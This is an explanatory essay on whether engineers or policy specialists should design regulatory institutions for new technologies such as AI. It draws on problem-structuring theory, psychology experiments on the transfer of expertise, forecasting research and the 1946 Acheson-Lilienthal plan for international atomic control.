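# Engineers, policy specialists and the design of regulatory institutions

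## The dispute and the two kinds of problem behind it

A regulatory institution, such as an aviation authority, drug agency or financial supervisor, is a body with a mandate, powers, staff, money and procedures for making or enforcing rules. Designing one means choosing what it is for, what it may compel people to do, who sits on it, who pays for it, who can overrule it and how it may change its own rules. When the technology is new and difficult, two groups have a claim to this work. Engineers (here including natural scientists and programmers) know how the technology works. Policy specialists (lawyers, economists, political scientists, diplomats and administrators) know how rules and organisations work in practice. Governments had to choose between the two groups over atomic energy in 1946, and they face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI).

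The economist Tyler Cowen's 2023 Mercatus Center column, *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, states below its headline that creating checks and balances for AI is a task for social and political scientists. Cowen began with the Covid-19 pandemic. Public-health officials learn to put safety above all else, he wrote, and they often had the dominant voice in decisions that also did economic damage.

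Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist at the same research centre, made a longer case in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*. He complained that Congress and the White House had filled almost every federal AI body with technologists. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. This count is imprecise, since an executive at a technology company may be a lawyer by training. He also cited the sponsor of a New Jersey bill to create an "artificial intelligence officer", who said that people with deep experience of the field, rather than legislators, should frame the state's policy.

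Other researchers worry that governments write rules nobody can carry out. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared AI policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of technical research. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, yet in 2024 nobody had a method for verifying that a company was training a large model. The Act also calls for biases in data sets to be mitigated, which requires a definition of fairness that researchers have not agreed on. *Position* concludes that shortages of tools and talent might weaken governance and could make some rules counterproductive. The 2026 proposals for an American AI regulator have made this disagreement a practical one.

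### What technical knowledge is supposed to do

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three claims: that designing a regulator successfully requires technical knowledge, that technical knowledge improves the design, and that a person who has it needs little else. Hardly anyone explicitly defends the third. Reuel and colleagues reject "techno-solutionist" approaches and ask for work that combines law, politics and technology. Mittelsteadt grants that most governance bodies have too little technical capacity. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger's essay for the Edinburgh Futures Institute, *A shrinking path to safety*, criticises the British government for recruiting too narrowly for its Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit it was staffing in 2023 to study the most capable AI models. But the essay begins by accepting that the government must acquire a great deal of technical expertise. Oduro and Kneese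 (2024), in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, likewise object only to using technical assessments alone.

The parties agree more about the need for technical knowledge than their titles suggest. They disagree about where in the institution it belongs, which depends on the role a technical expert plays. An expert who designs the institution decides its mandate and powers. An adviser supplies facts and warnings, which the designer may ignore. A staff member works inside the institution once it exists, running tests and reading what companies file. An expert with a veto can stop a decision that everyone else supports.

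Reuel and colleagues mostly want staff and advisers who can tell a government which risks are real, turn a phrase such as "high-risk system" into usable criteria, and check whether developers comply. The New Jersey sponsor wanted experts who would come close to writing the rules. An agency's need for experts who can evaluate a model does not show that those experts should design the agency, though people arguing about AI often infer one from the other. Hospitals need surgeons, but nobody concludes that surgeons should write the law of medical negligence.

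In practice, an adviser who holds no office can come close to writing policy by giving legislators their starting point. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested at a Senate hearing that the government license powerful AI models. Mittelsteadt reports that Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the idea before the end of the month.

### Well-defined, ill-structured and wicked problems

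The case against engineers as authors rests on a theory about problems. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and computer reasoning, set out its standard terms. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well structured problem, called a well-defined problem here. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, the solver can represent the permitted moves between states and, fourth, any knowledge that may turn out to be relevant. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search. A problem is ill-structured to the extent that it lacks these features, so the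 difference is one of degree.

Two planning theorists, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, called the problems at the far end of the scale "wicked". In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they argued that further study could not supply the missing test of success, because a society of many groups has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. A policy therefore cannot be correct or false in the way that a calculation can, and it makes sense to call a solution optimal only under severe qualifications. An ill-structured problem may need only a clearer brief, whereas the people affected by a wicked problem disagree about what the brief should be.

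In 1969, people drew the same contrast when they complained that Americans could put men on the moon but could not build adequate housing. Time's *The Moon and Middle America* already called this complaint a cliché. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* recounts how the civil-rights leader Ralph Abernathy marched with poor families to protest the cost of the coming launch. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, told him that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play".

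The economist Richard Nelson took up the question in a 1977 book, *The Moon and the Ghetto*, and in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011) he was still asking why medicine had advanced so far and the teaching of children so little. His most detailed answer is in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), which separates physical technologies, which resemble recipes or blueprints, from social technologies, which are ways of dividing and coordinating work among people. Physical technologies improve quickly when people can isolate them from their surroundings, vary one thing, measure the result and repeat the procedure elsewhere. Ships' crews could use lime juice against scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because almost nobody gets the instruction "drink lime juice" wrong. A teaching method that succeeds in one school is hard to describe precisely and often fails in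 the next. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* summarises a similar comparison that Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz later made between vaccinating children and teaching them to read.

Nelson thought human complexity was only part of the explanation. He counted breast cancer among the stubborn problems, even though its treatments are physical, because doctors could not get clear evidence about which treatments worked. On this account, poor feedback slows progress, and feedback on social arrangements is usually poor.

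### A rocket stage and a licensing agency

The calculation of a rocket's trajectory is a stock classroom example of a well-defined problem; SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a page for teachers, lists it beside solving an equation for x. The specification of a rocket stage has much the same character once somebody has fixed the payload and the speed that the stage must add. The basic relation is

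Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the gain in speed, v the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at ignition (payload included) and m₁ the mass when the fuel runs out. Take a required gain of 3,300 metres per second and an exhaust speed of 3,000. The logarithm must then equal 1.1, so the mass at ignition must be about three times the mass at burnout, and two-thirds of what leaves the ground must be propellant. Gravity and air resistance raise the requirement by amounts that engineers can estimate. The team can fire the engine on a test stand, change the nozzle and fire it again. If the stage gains only 3,000 metres per second in flight, it has failed, and nobody on the team will dispute it.

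Suppose a legislature creates an agency to license launches of the same rocket, and the first draft of its mandate requires it to permit launches that are "acceptably safe". An engineer can estimate the chance that debris will hit a town. But that estimate doesn't determine whether one chance in a million is acceptable, or whether people under the flight path, who never agreed to the risk, should count for more than the crew, who did. Nor does it determine whether the agency should promote the launch industry as well as restrain it. Better physics would not settle these questions, because answering them requires choosing among different people's interests.

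The companies that the agency regulates also react to it, which a fuel tank cannot do. If the agency punishes every fault that a company reports, companies may report fewer faults. If licence fees fund the agency, it has a reason to grant licences. The legislature also cannot test the agency as engineers test an engine on a stand. Ten years without an accident might mean that the agency is excellent, that it has been lucky, or that its terms were so strict that hardly anyone launched. The legislature cannot rerun the decade under different rules to find out.

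The mandate thus fails Simon's first test, which requires a definite criterion of success, and his fifth, which requires an accurate model of how the world will respond. Parts of the agency's work still pass the tests. Devising the method for calculating debris risk, for example, is an engineering task that a lawyer would probably get wrong without help.

### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accepted this contrast but drew the opposite lesson. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) agreed that social problems are harder than technical ones because solving them requires persuading great numbers of people to behave differently. He therefore looked for technical ways to avoid having to persuade them. A safer car saves lives without making anyone a better driver. A woman with an intrauterine device makes one decision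 about birth control instead of deciding every day to take the pill. Weinberg also credited the hydrogen bomb with a partial and fragile peace that centuries of moral teaching had not produced. If he was right, the engineer's habit of turning a social problem into a technical one is a strength, and policy specialists may be too quick to assume that only laws and incentives will work.

Some of his examples have aged badly. He expected huge nuclear desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but nuclear desalination never spread on that scale. His argument still applies directly to regulation. Reuel and colleagues mention proposals for computer chips that would limit or report how many computations they perform. A regulator would then depend less on each company's honesty about its training runs, so an engineer who made such chips work would make a hard enforcement problem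 easier. Somebody would still have to require manufacturers to fit them, choose the reporting threshold, and decide who reads the reports and what happens to a company that breaks the limit.

Weinberg himself wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and that they replace one social problem with another. He conceded that technology would never replace social engineering and claimed only that it buys time and widens the options. Johnston (2018), in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, asks engineers to also take into account the people a fix does not benefit, including marginal groups and future generations.

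### Is engineering so well-defined?

An engineer might reasonably object that the rocket example is unfair, because others argued about the payload, the orbit and the budget before the team started its calculation, and that was engineering too. Simon would agree. His paper set out to show that no real boundary separates the two kinds of problem, and he came close to saying that there are no well-defined problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

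He illustrated the point with an official's account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords specified the speed, range, guns and armour. Naval constructors sketched alternatives, and the departments for engines, ordnance, torpedoes, signals and so on joined in turn. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Late in the process their requirements conflicted, and they held round-table conferences to decide which to give up. Each department had a fairly well-defined task, but the process as a whole met none of the six criteria. Anyone who has managed such a project has practised negotiation, compromise and the division of authority.

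System-safety engineers study organisations, because they trace accidents to schedules, reporting lines and maintenance budgets as well as to broken parts. It would be odd to disqualify them from designing a regulator because they are engineers, or to cite them as proof that a specialist in neural networks is qualified to design one.

Simon's account of how an architect designs a house helps to locate the difference. The architect works on one small, well-defined piece at a time, while continually recalling requirements that the client never stated, such as the coldest temperature the heating must cope with. Simon thought that this needed no special kind of reasoning, but it does need a memory well stocked with knowledge of the trade. Somebody designing an agency has to recall, at the right moment, what courts have done with vague mandates or how an agency funded by fees came to treat the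 firms that paid them. On this view, an engineer who has spent twenty years inside regulators is better placed than a lawyer with no such experience. Psychologists have studied in the laboratory whether skill in solving problems carries over without such a memory.

Policy specialists say they have both the memory and a method for using it. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* describes systematic procedures for structuring ill-structured problems as well as for solving them. How well such procedures work is less clear. Nelson, himself an economist, wrote that economics gives policy "only broad and uncertain guidance" because economists, like researchers on education, cannot precisely define and measure the things they care about. Policy specialists therefore have no science of institutions comparable to aeronautics. Their claim has to rest on knowing more cases and on the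 habit of asking how people will respond to a rule.

### The research-resource task force

Mittelsteadt gives one example of what goes wrong when technical experts lead. In 2020 Congress provided for a task force to study a national AI research resource, a shared facility that would give researchers and students computing power, data and support. The law, he reports, required all twelve members to be technical experts in AI or related fields. Their 104-page final report described in detail how the resource might work and who might administer it, but by his count it contained only two paragraphs on the problem the resource was meant to solve. He sees this as the economic problem of whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI. He cites market research indicating that in most cases it does not, and concludes that the task force designed a remedy for a "seemingly nonexistent problem".

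His reading can be disputed on several points. The task force's job was to study the creation of a resource, so Congress had already done much of what Simon calls formalising the problem. When engineers are asked for a product design and produce one, the result may reflect their instructions more than their training. The strength of this objection depends on how broad their statutory mandate was. His evidence about markets may also be irrelevant, because the resource was for researchers and students, and a university laboratory can lack computing power even where start-up companies can buy all they need.

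The staffing was not purely technical either, since the Biden administration added an economist and a nontechnical policy expert in supporting roles. The report still came out as it did. Perhaps they had too little authority to change it, or perhaps the members' training was not the cause. It is impossible to tell which from one report, with no economist-led task force for comparison. The pages on administration also count somewhat against Mittelsteadt's thesis, because they show computer scientists doing institutional design at length, whatever its quality. Mittelsteadt himself says that the resource may be a good idea and that the task force did not fail. The example supports the narrower point that whoever frames the question should include people able to ask whether the problem exists.

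### Legitimacy and capture

Even if an engineer were the most competent designer available, that competence would not make the engineer's rules legitimate. A rule is legitimate when the people bound by it accept that its maker had the right to make it. In their Edinburgh Futures Institute essay, Vallor and Luger asked which technical expert could say whose values the British government meant when it aimed to keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions". They also asked who decides that something is "low risk", and for whom the risk is low. If Rittel and Webber are right that no undisputed public good exists, somebody has to choose between rival versions of it, and people who favored another version will want to know who gave that person the authority.

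This objection applies equally to economists, lawyers and professors of public administration, who have no more right to settle such matters than rocket engineers do. The usual remedy is for an elected legislature to delegate the power, setting its purpose and keeping the ability to take it back. The legitimacy an expert then needs depends on the role. An adviser needs little because somebody else answers for the decision, but an author or someone with a veto needs much more.

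Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. The regulated companies care intensely about every ruling, while the public hardly notices most of them. Companies also hold information that the regulator needs, and they may be the next employer of its staff. Capture is harder to avoid where the people who understand a technology best already work for the companies that sell it. Even strict rules can benefit an incumbent. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration or approval schemes could shut out competitors and favour large AI companies.

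However, influence alone does not prove capture. Mittelsteadt notes that the British government changed its tone on AI after Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of leading AI companies in 2023. That change is consistent with either undue influence or ministers learning something true.

### The choices every designer makes

Anyone who designs a regulator has to settle the matters below, even if only by leaving them vague. Technical knowledge helps with each but does not fully decide any of them.

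| Choice | What the designer must settle | What technical knowledge can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The body's purpose and scope, and what it must weigh against safety | Which hazards are plausible, and where a legal definition of the technology will break down |
| Powers | Whether the body can inspect, license, fine or halt an activity, or only advise | What an inspection can detect, and how far in advance |
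| Membership and staff | Who appoints the members, from which professions and for how long, and whether they may come from the industry or leave for it | Which skills the daily work requires |
| Funding | Taxes, licence fees or a levy on the industry | What testing and equipment will cost |
| Accountability | Who can overturn a decision, dismiss the members or demand their reasons | Which records would let an outsider check a technical finding |
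| Changing the rules | Who may amend them, by what majority and how fast, and whether they lapse | How soon a numerical threshold will go out of date |

The designer must also decide whether the state should regulate the industry itself. The main alternative is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a government agency's supervision. This brings technical knowledge closer to the decisions, but also gives the regulated companies more influence over them.

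## Experiments on whether expertise carries over

Simon's account of design leaves open whether someone who solves problems well in one field will also solve them well in another. Psychologists call this carrying over of skill "transfer". An engineer who designs a regulatory institution depends on transfer, as does a lawyer who moves from banking rules to AI.

### Chemists at the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture

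Voss, Greene, Post and Penner came close to testing the engineer's case in 1983. They asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and to explain how they would raise production. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other regions, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Schunn and Anderson (1999) describe the comparison in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, but credit it to another 1983 paper, by Voss, Tyler and Yengo.

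The participants gave their answers aloud, and the researchers analysed the transcripts. Voss later explained his method for analysing such answers in *Toulmin’s Model and the Solving of Ill-Structured Problems* (2005). He began with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the facts offered for it (the datum), the principle linking the two (the warrant) and the support for that principle (the backing). Speakers almost never stated their warrants, though they gave plenty of backing. Because Toulmin's model does not represent the steps of solving a problem, Voss added a higher level that recorded which goal each argument served.

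Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. A concrete solution might be to send more tractors, while an abstract one might be to give farm workers a reason to produce more and derive specific policies from that. Only the Soviet specialists defended their solutions with long chains of argument. The chemists did no differently from the undergraduates on any of these measures.

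A designer who rushes past defining the problem could do a lot of damage, and Mittelsteadt accused the research-resource task force of rushing in this way. But the experiment is weaker evidence against technical experts than it appears. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills and lacked only the knowledge to use them. The chemists also matched students who were taking a course on the country and had probably read more about it. The researchers scored the form of the answers and could not test whose plan would have grown more wheat. Political scientists may give abstract, carefully framed answers partly because their profession rewards them.

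The political scientists from outside Soviet studies framed the problem as the specialists did, but their chains of argument were as short as the chemists'. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, cites Voss's work as showing that experts without knowledge of the particular subject still identified more general subproblems than novices. Similarly, a professor of public administration who knows little about AI would probably ask good questions about a proposed AI agency but run out of arguments early.

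### Designing a cola test

Other experiments suggest that the kind of task matters more than the name of the discipline. Schraagen (1989), in *How do experts solve unfamiliar problems*, asked eleven people to design an experiment on whether drinkers can identify brands of cola by taste alone. Five had years of practice designing experiments, though none had studied taste. The other six had never designed one themselves. Schraagen listed 71 things a designer might consider, such as which irrelevant factors to control, and gave participants a point for each one they mentioned.

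The experienced designers averaged 17.4 points and the novices 8.3. One of the experienced designers had a doctorate in physics and scored 15, more than any novice. A novice with a master's degree in physics scored 12, and one with a master's in computer science scored 5. The experienced physicist's skill apparently carried over to psychology because the task was still to design an experiment. The averages are rough because there were only eleven participants, and participants earned points for mentioning something even if they didn't handle it well.

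Schraagen later ran a larger version in which specialists in the psychology of taste also took part. Schunn and Anderson report that psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists did, but that other specialists rated the non-specialists' designs much lower. Their plans were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. A statute drafted by an engineer or a lawyer could fail in the same way if its clauses were consistent but no inspector could carry them out.

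### What two years of graduate school change

The Soviet farm experiment compared people who had already chosen their professions, so it cannot separate the effect of training from the traits of people who become chemists. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), addressed this by testing the same students twice, at the start of graduate courses in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan and again two years later.

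Part of the test measured statistical and methodological reasoning. In one question, a mayor defends his police chief by saying that crime has fallen 12 per cent since the chief took office. The student must choose the fact that would most undermine this claim. The correct answer is that crime fell 18 per cent in the two most similar cities nearby. Another part measured conditional reasoning, or reasoning about rules of the form "if this, then that". In one question, a health official at Manila airport must check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. The official needs to look only at the forms of people who are entering and of people without the inoculation.

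The table gives the size of the change over two years. Each figure is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the students' individual changes, calculated here by dividing the published paired *t* value by the square root of the number of students.

| Field | Students tested twice | Statistical and methodological reasoning | Conditional reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
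| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | Below 0.24 (not significant) | Below 0.24 (not significant) |

Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year with third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the social branches of psychology, first-year students averaged 40.5 per cent on statistical and methodological reasoning, and third-year students averaged 64.2 per cent. The averages for chemistry students were 29.0 per cent in the first year and 33.8 per cent in the third, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students in the laboratory branches of psychology, such as physiological psychology, did not improve either, though there were only 17 of them.

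Lehman and colleagues' explanation is that students learn the kinds of rule their field makes them practise. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with chance and with several causes at once. Lawyers practise the logic of permissions and obligations. Chemists in their first years of graduate work have "the luxury of not being confronted with messy problems".

These results don't clearly favour either engineers or policy specialists. Law students became no better at seeing the flaw in the mayor's claim, which takes the same kind of reasoning as judging whether a regulator has made anything safer. Lehman and colleagues did not test engineers, but by their explanation, a machine-learning researcher who works every day with noisy data and misleading correlations should resemble the psychologists more than the chemists. The chemistry sample was also very small, partly because 13 of the 31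 students first tested had left the programme.

There is similar evidence for the rules of economics. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) found that training in cost-benefit rules changed both how people reasoned and how they said they behaved. A brief course also affected untrained people who were randomly assigned to take it. An engineer can therefore learn at least part of how economists think without becoming an economist.

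### Near and far transfer

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists doubted that training of this sort could carry over at all. Edward Thorndike found in the early 1900s that practice at estimating the area of rectangles of one size helped people little with rectangles of another size and shape. Lehman and colleagues cite later experiments, including one by Simon and John Hayes, in which people who had learned to solve one puzzle were no better at another with the same formal structure. Perkins and Salomon, in *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?*, concluded that people who explained skill entirely by specialist knowledge and people who explained it entirely by general strategies had both oversimplified.

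Much of the disagreement came from researchers using the word "transfer" for very different things. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, proposed a scheme to sort them out. It describes what a person transfers by the kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle, for example), by the change in performance that the researcher measures, and by how much the person must remember without a prompt. It then describes how far the new setting lies from the old one along six dimensions:

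- the field of knowledge
- the physical place
- the time that has passed
- the purpose of the activity, such as study, work or play
- the social setting, for instance working alone or in a group
- the form of the task, such as writing, speaking or building something

The more that changes on these dimensions, the farther the transfer. An engineer who leaves a manufacturer to inspect aircraft engines for an aviation authority makes a fairly near transfer, since the engines and many of the tests are the same. If the same engineer drafts the authority's founding statute, the transfer is far on almost every dimension. The field is now law and politics, the product is a text, the work happens among opponents, and the engineer may be drawing on lessons from a project ten years earlier.

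The demand on memory is probably the hardest part. The police-chief question gives the right answer as one of four options, so a student only has to recognise it. A legislator's adviser has to think of the ways a proposed agency could go wrong without being given a list. Lehman and colleagues therefore showed that reasoning can carry over from one subject to a very different one, but under conditions that made this easy.

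### How well political experts predict

A policy specialist could still argue that people who have studied institutions for years know how institutions behave. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing a version of this claim. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected some 82,000 probability estimates from them. For a typical question, each expert assigned probabilities to three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

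Tetlock scored the answers by adding up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing and gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67. An expert who puts 80 per cent on one outcome and 10 per cent on each of the others scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong. If that expert is overconfident and is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, their average score is worse than that of the person who knows nothing.

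On average, the experts did little better than this know-nothing strategy. Simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue beat them, and formal statistical models beat them by more. The experts did outperform undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. But specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region or subject than experts who specialized in something else. The better forecasters tended to draw on many ideas and to doubt themselves, whatever their profession. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse, particularly on long-range questions within their own specialty.

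This is a problem for policy specialists, because much of their claim to design regulators rests on anticipating how people will respond to a rule. But Tetlock did not compare political experts with engineers on the same questions, and nothing in his results suggests that engineers would have beaten the trend line. His questions were also mostly about events such as elections, wars and growth rates. How companies will respond to a particular penalty is a narrower question, and experience with other agencies is directly relevant to it.

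The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions about policy, has compared AI experts with generalists. In a 2022 tournament it collected forecasts from 80 experts on catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups on the questions settled by then. The experts were closer on four questions about how well AI systems would do at mathematics and other tests, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, against 9.7 per cent for the superforecasters. One outcome was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which the experts gave 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

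Both groups underestimated the technology, though the specialists were closer. The test had only four questions, and they were related, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all of them. Still, the result fits the idea that technical experts are useful advisers on what a technology will soon be able to do. It doesn't show whether they can predict how an agency will behave.

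Making a forecast or describing a plan aloud differs from designing a working institution. A designer who expects to be wrong can require a review after three years or make the thresholds easy to amend, whereas a forecaster is judged on the number given. Tetlock's results may therefore support making rules easier to change more than they support taking the work away from policy specialists. Psychologists have not run an experiment in which engineers and lawyers each set up a real agency, and a government would probably not allow one.

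### Trespassing and talking shop

*Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, discusses experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for many diseases. A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both, and often cannot tell that anything is missing. Trespassers may reply that their skills carry over, but that is an empirical claim, and the example of the chemists at the imaginary Soviet ministry is a reason to be cautious about it.

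Ballantyne also discusses questions that need evidence or skills from more than one field. How to design an AI regulator is one of these, so a lawyer who writes a legal definition of "high-risk model" without help is trespassing, and so is a programmer who decides how courts should review the agency. If experts avoided all trespassing, nobody could answer such questions. Ballantyne advises experts to be less confident outside their own field and to work with experts in the other fields involved.

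That cooperation can succeed only if the two sides understand each other. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about it competently without being able to do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers to the same questions about the field. Nine other researchers in it read both sets and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

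Collins still could not have built a detector. But his achievement shows that an outsider can learn enough to follow a technical argument, notice an evasive answer and ask what the experts have left out. Learning this much can take years, which Collins spent talking to physicists. A test of one man by nine judges cannot establish how many people could do the same.

### Retraining

Technical people can retrain for policy in several ways. Since 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships that place scientists and engineers in government, usually for a year or two. Others take a degree in public policy or law, or join an agency and stay. Part of this retraining consists of learning general rules, such as looking for a comparison group or considering what the best alternative would yield. Lehman's and Larrick's results suggest that students can learn these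 rules within two years, and some of them much faster. Parts of institutional design with a developed theory, such as auction design, are also well suited to study.

The store of cases that Simon thought a designer needs takes longer to build. An engineer fresh from a policy degree may frame a problem well and then run short of arguments, like the political scientists who didn't specialize in the Soviet Union. Fluency could hide this, because after a year in a legislature an engineer can talk convincingly about mandates and judicial review, which is interactional expertise, without ever having drafted a rule that a company's lawyers then tried to break. People hiring a designer should ask what the candidate has drafted or run, and what happened to it.

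Lawyers who learn the technology face the same limit, but it may matter less for the job they want. Someone drafting an agency's powers needs to know what a model evaluation can detect and when a developer's answer is evasive. Interactional expertise would be enough for that, provided the agency also employs people who can run the evaluation. An engineer who wants to write the statute needs contributory expertise in policy, because writing it is the policy specialist's own work.

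## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In January 1946 the American government asked a physicist, an industrial chemist, an engineer, a telephone executive and a lawyer to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs, but the previous November it had joined Britain and Canada in declaring that no country could keep a monopoly of them and that there was no adequate military defence against them. The United Nations was about to set up an Atomic Energy Commission to discuss the problem, and the American delegate would need a proposal.

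James Byrnes, the secretary of state, first appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study safeguards. Its members included Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, and the scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The committee decided that nobody could judge safeguards apart from a plan, so it recruited the five men as a Board of Consultants to write one. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international body that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. People usually call this the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

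### Who sat on the board

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Charles Thomas, technical director of the chemical company Monsanto, had advised the Manhattan Project on chemistry. Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Chester Barnard ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company and had written a well-known book on why people cooperate in organisations. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold their electricity. The plan needed the Soviet Union's consent most, but none of the five was a diplomat or a specialist on that country.

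The plan is often remembered as the work of scientists. An official history reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the report primarily to Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe him as the leader of the consultants, although Lilienthal was the chair. The report was unanimous and doesn't show who contributed which ideas. Oppenheimer no doubt supplied much of the physics and perhaps much else, but the proposed authority, which would own plants and dispose of the power they produced, also looks much like the corporation that Lilienthal already ran.

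The board worked almost full-time for more than seven weeks, visited the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and revised its draft twice after discussions with Acheson's committee. Its members started with very different views and expected only to list the alternatives, but they ended in agreement. The Acheson-Lilienthal report expresses their belief that others who studied the same facts would have a similar experience. This was optimistic, because the five were all Americans with the same assignment, and Soviet officials could accept the same facts about uranium and still want something different.

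### Why inspection would not be enough

The board rejected the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build atomic bombs and international inspectors would check. Its reasons were partly technical and partly to do with people.

International control was technically difficult because generating nuclear power and making a bomb involve many of the same steps. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with a small amount of uranium-235, a lighter isotope (variant of the same element) that can be used in a bomb. A country can separate out the uranium-235, or it can run a reactor that turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. The same reactor produces heat, which can be used to generate electricity. An inspector at a nationally owned reactor would therefore have to establish that the owner was not diverting some of the legally produced plutonium.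 Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of.

The board thought the human difficulties were even more serious. It cited an estimate in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that a single diffusion plant, which separates isotopes by passing a gas through barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The board predicted that able people would not want such a dreary job and that the plant's staff would resent foreigners with special privileges. Every check would also imply that the host government might be lying. Each country, fearing what others were hiding, would then have a reason to start its own secret programme.

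The first set of reasons rested on physics and industrial experience. The second rested on guesses about workers, officials and governments, which the board supported with comparisons, such as one with the kind of men who had joined America's Prohibition squads. The guesses were reasonable, but the board could not test them. The supposed scientists' plan therefore depended most on a judgement about organisations.

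### Why an international body should own the dangerous plants

The board then looked for a way to narrow the problem. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could help produce bomb material, but only in a country that already had a fair amount of uranium. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred only under special conditions. A body that controlled uranium, with some rules for thorium as a precaution, would therefore control every known route to a bomb.

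This part of the physics has held up well. The board thought people might never achieve fusion, the process that powers the sun, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. However, a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered it.

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, with a monopoly of four kinds of "dangerous" activity:

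- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Under this monopoly, any national uranium mine would be a violation, so an inspector would not have to prove what the ore was for, as would be necessary if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The board called the opening of such a mine a "red light". Outlawing a visible act to avoid having to prove a hidden motive is as much a lawyer's idea as a physicist's. The ban was practical because uranium then had few commercial uses, so little else would be disrupted.

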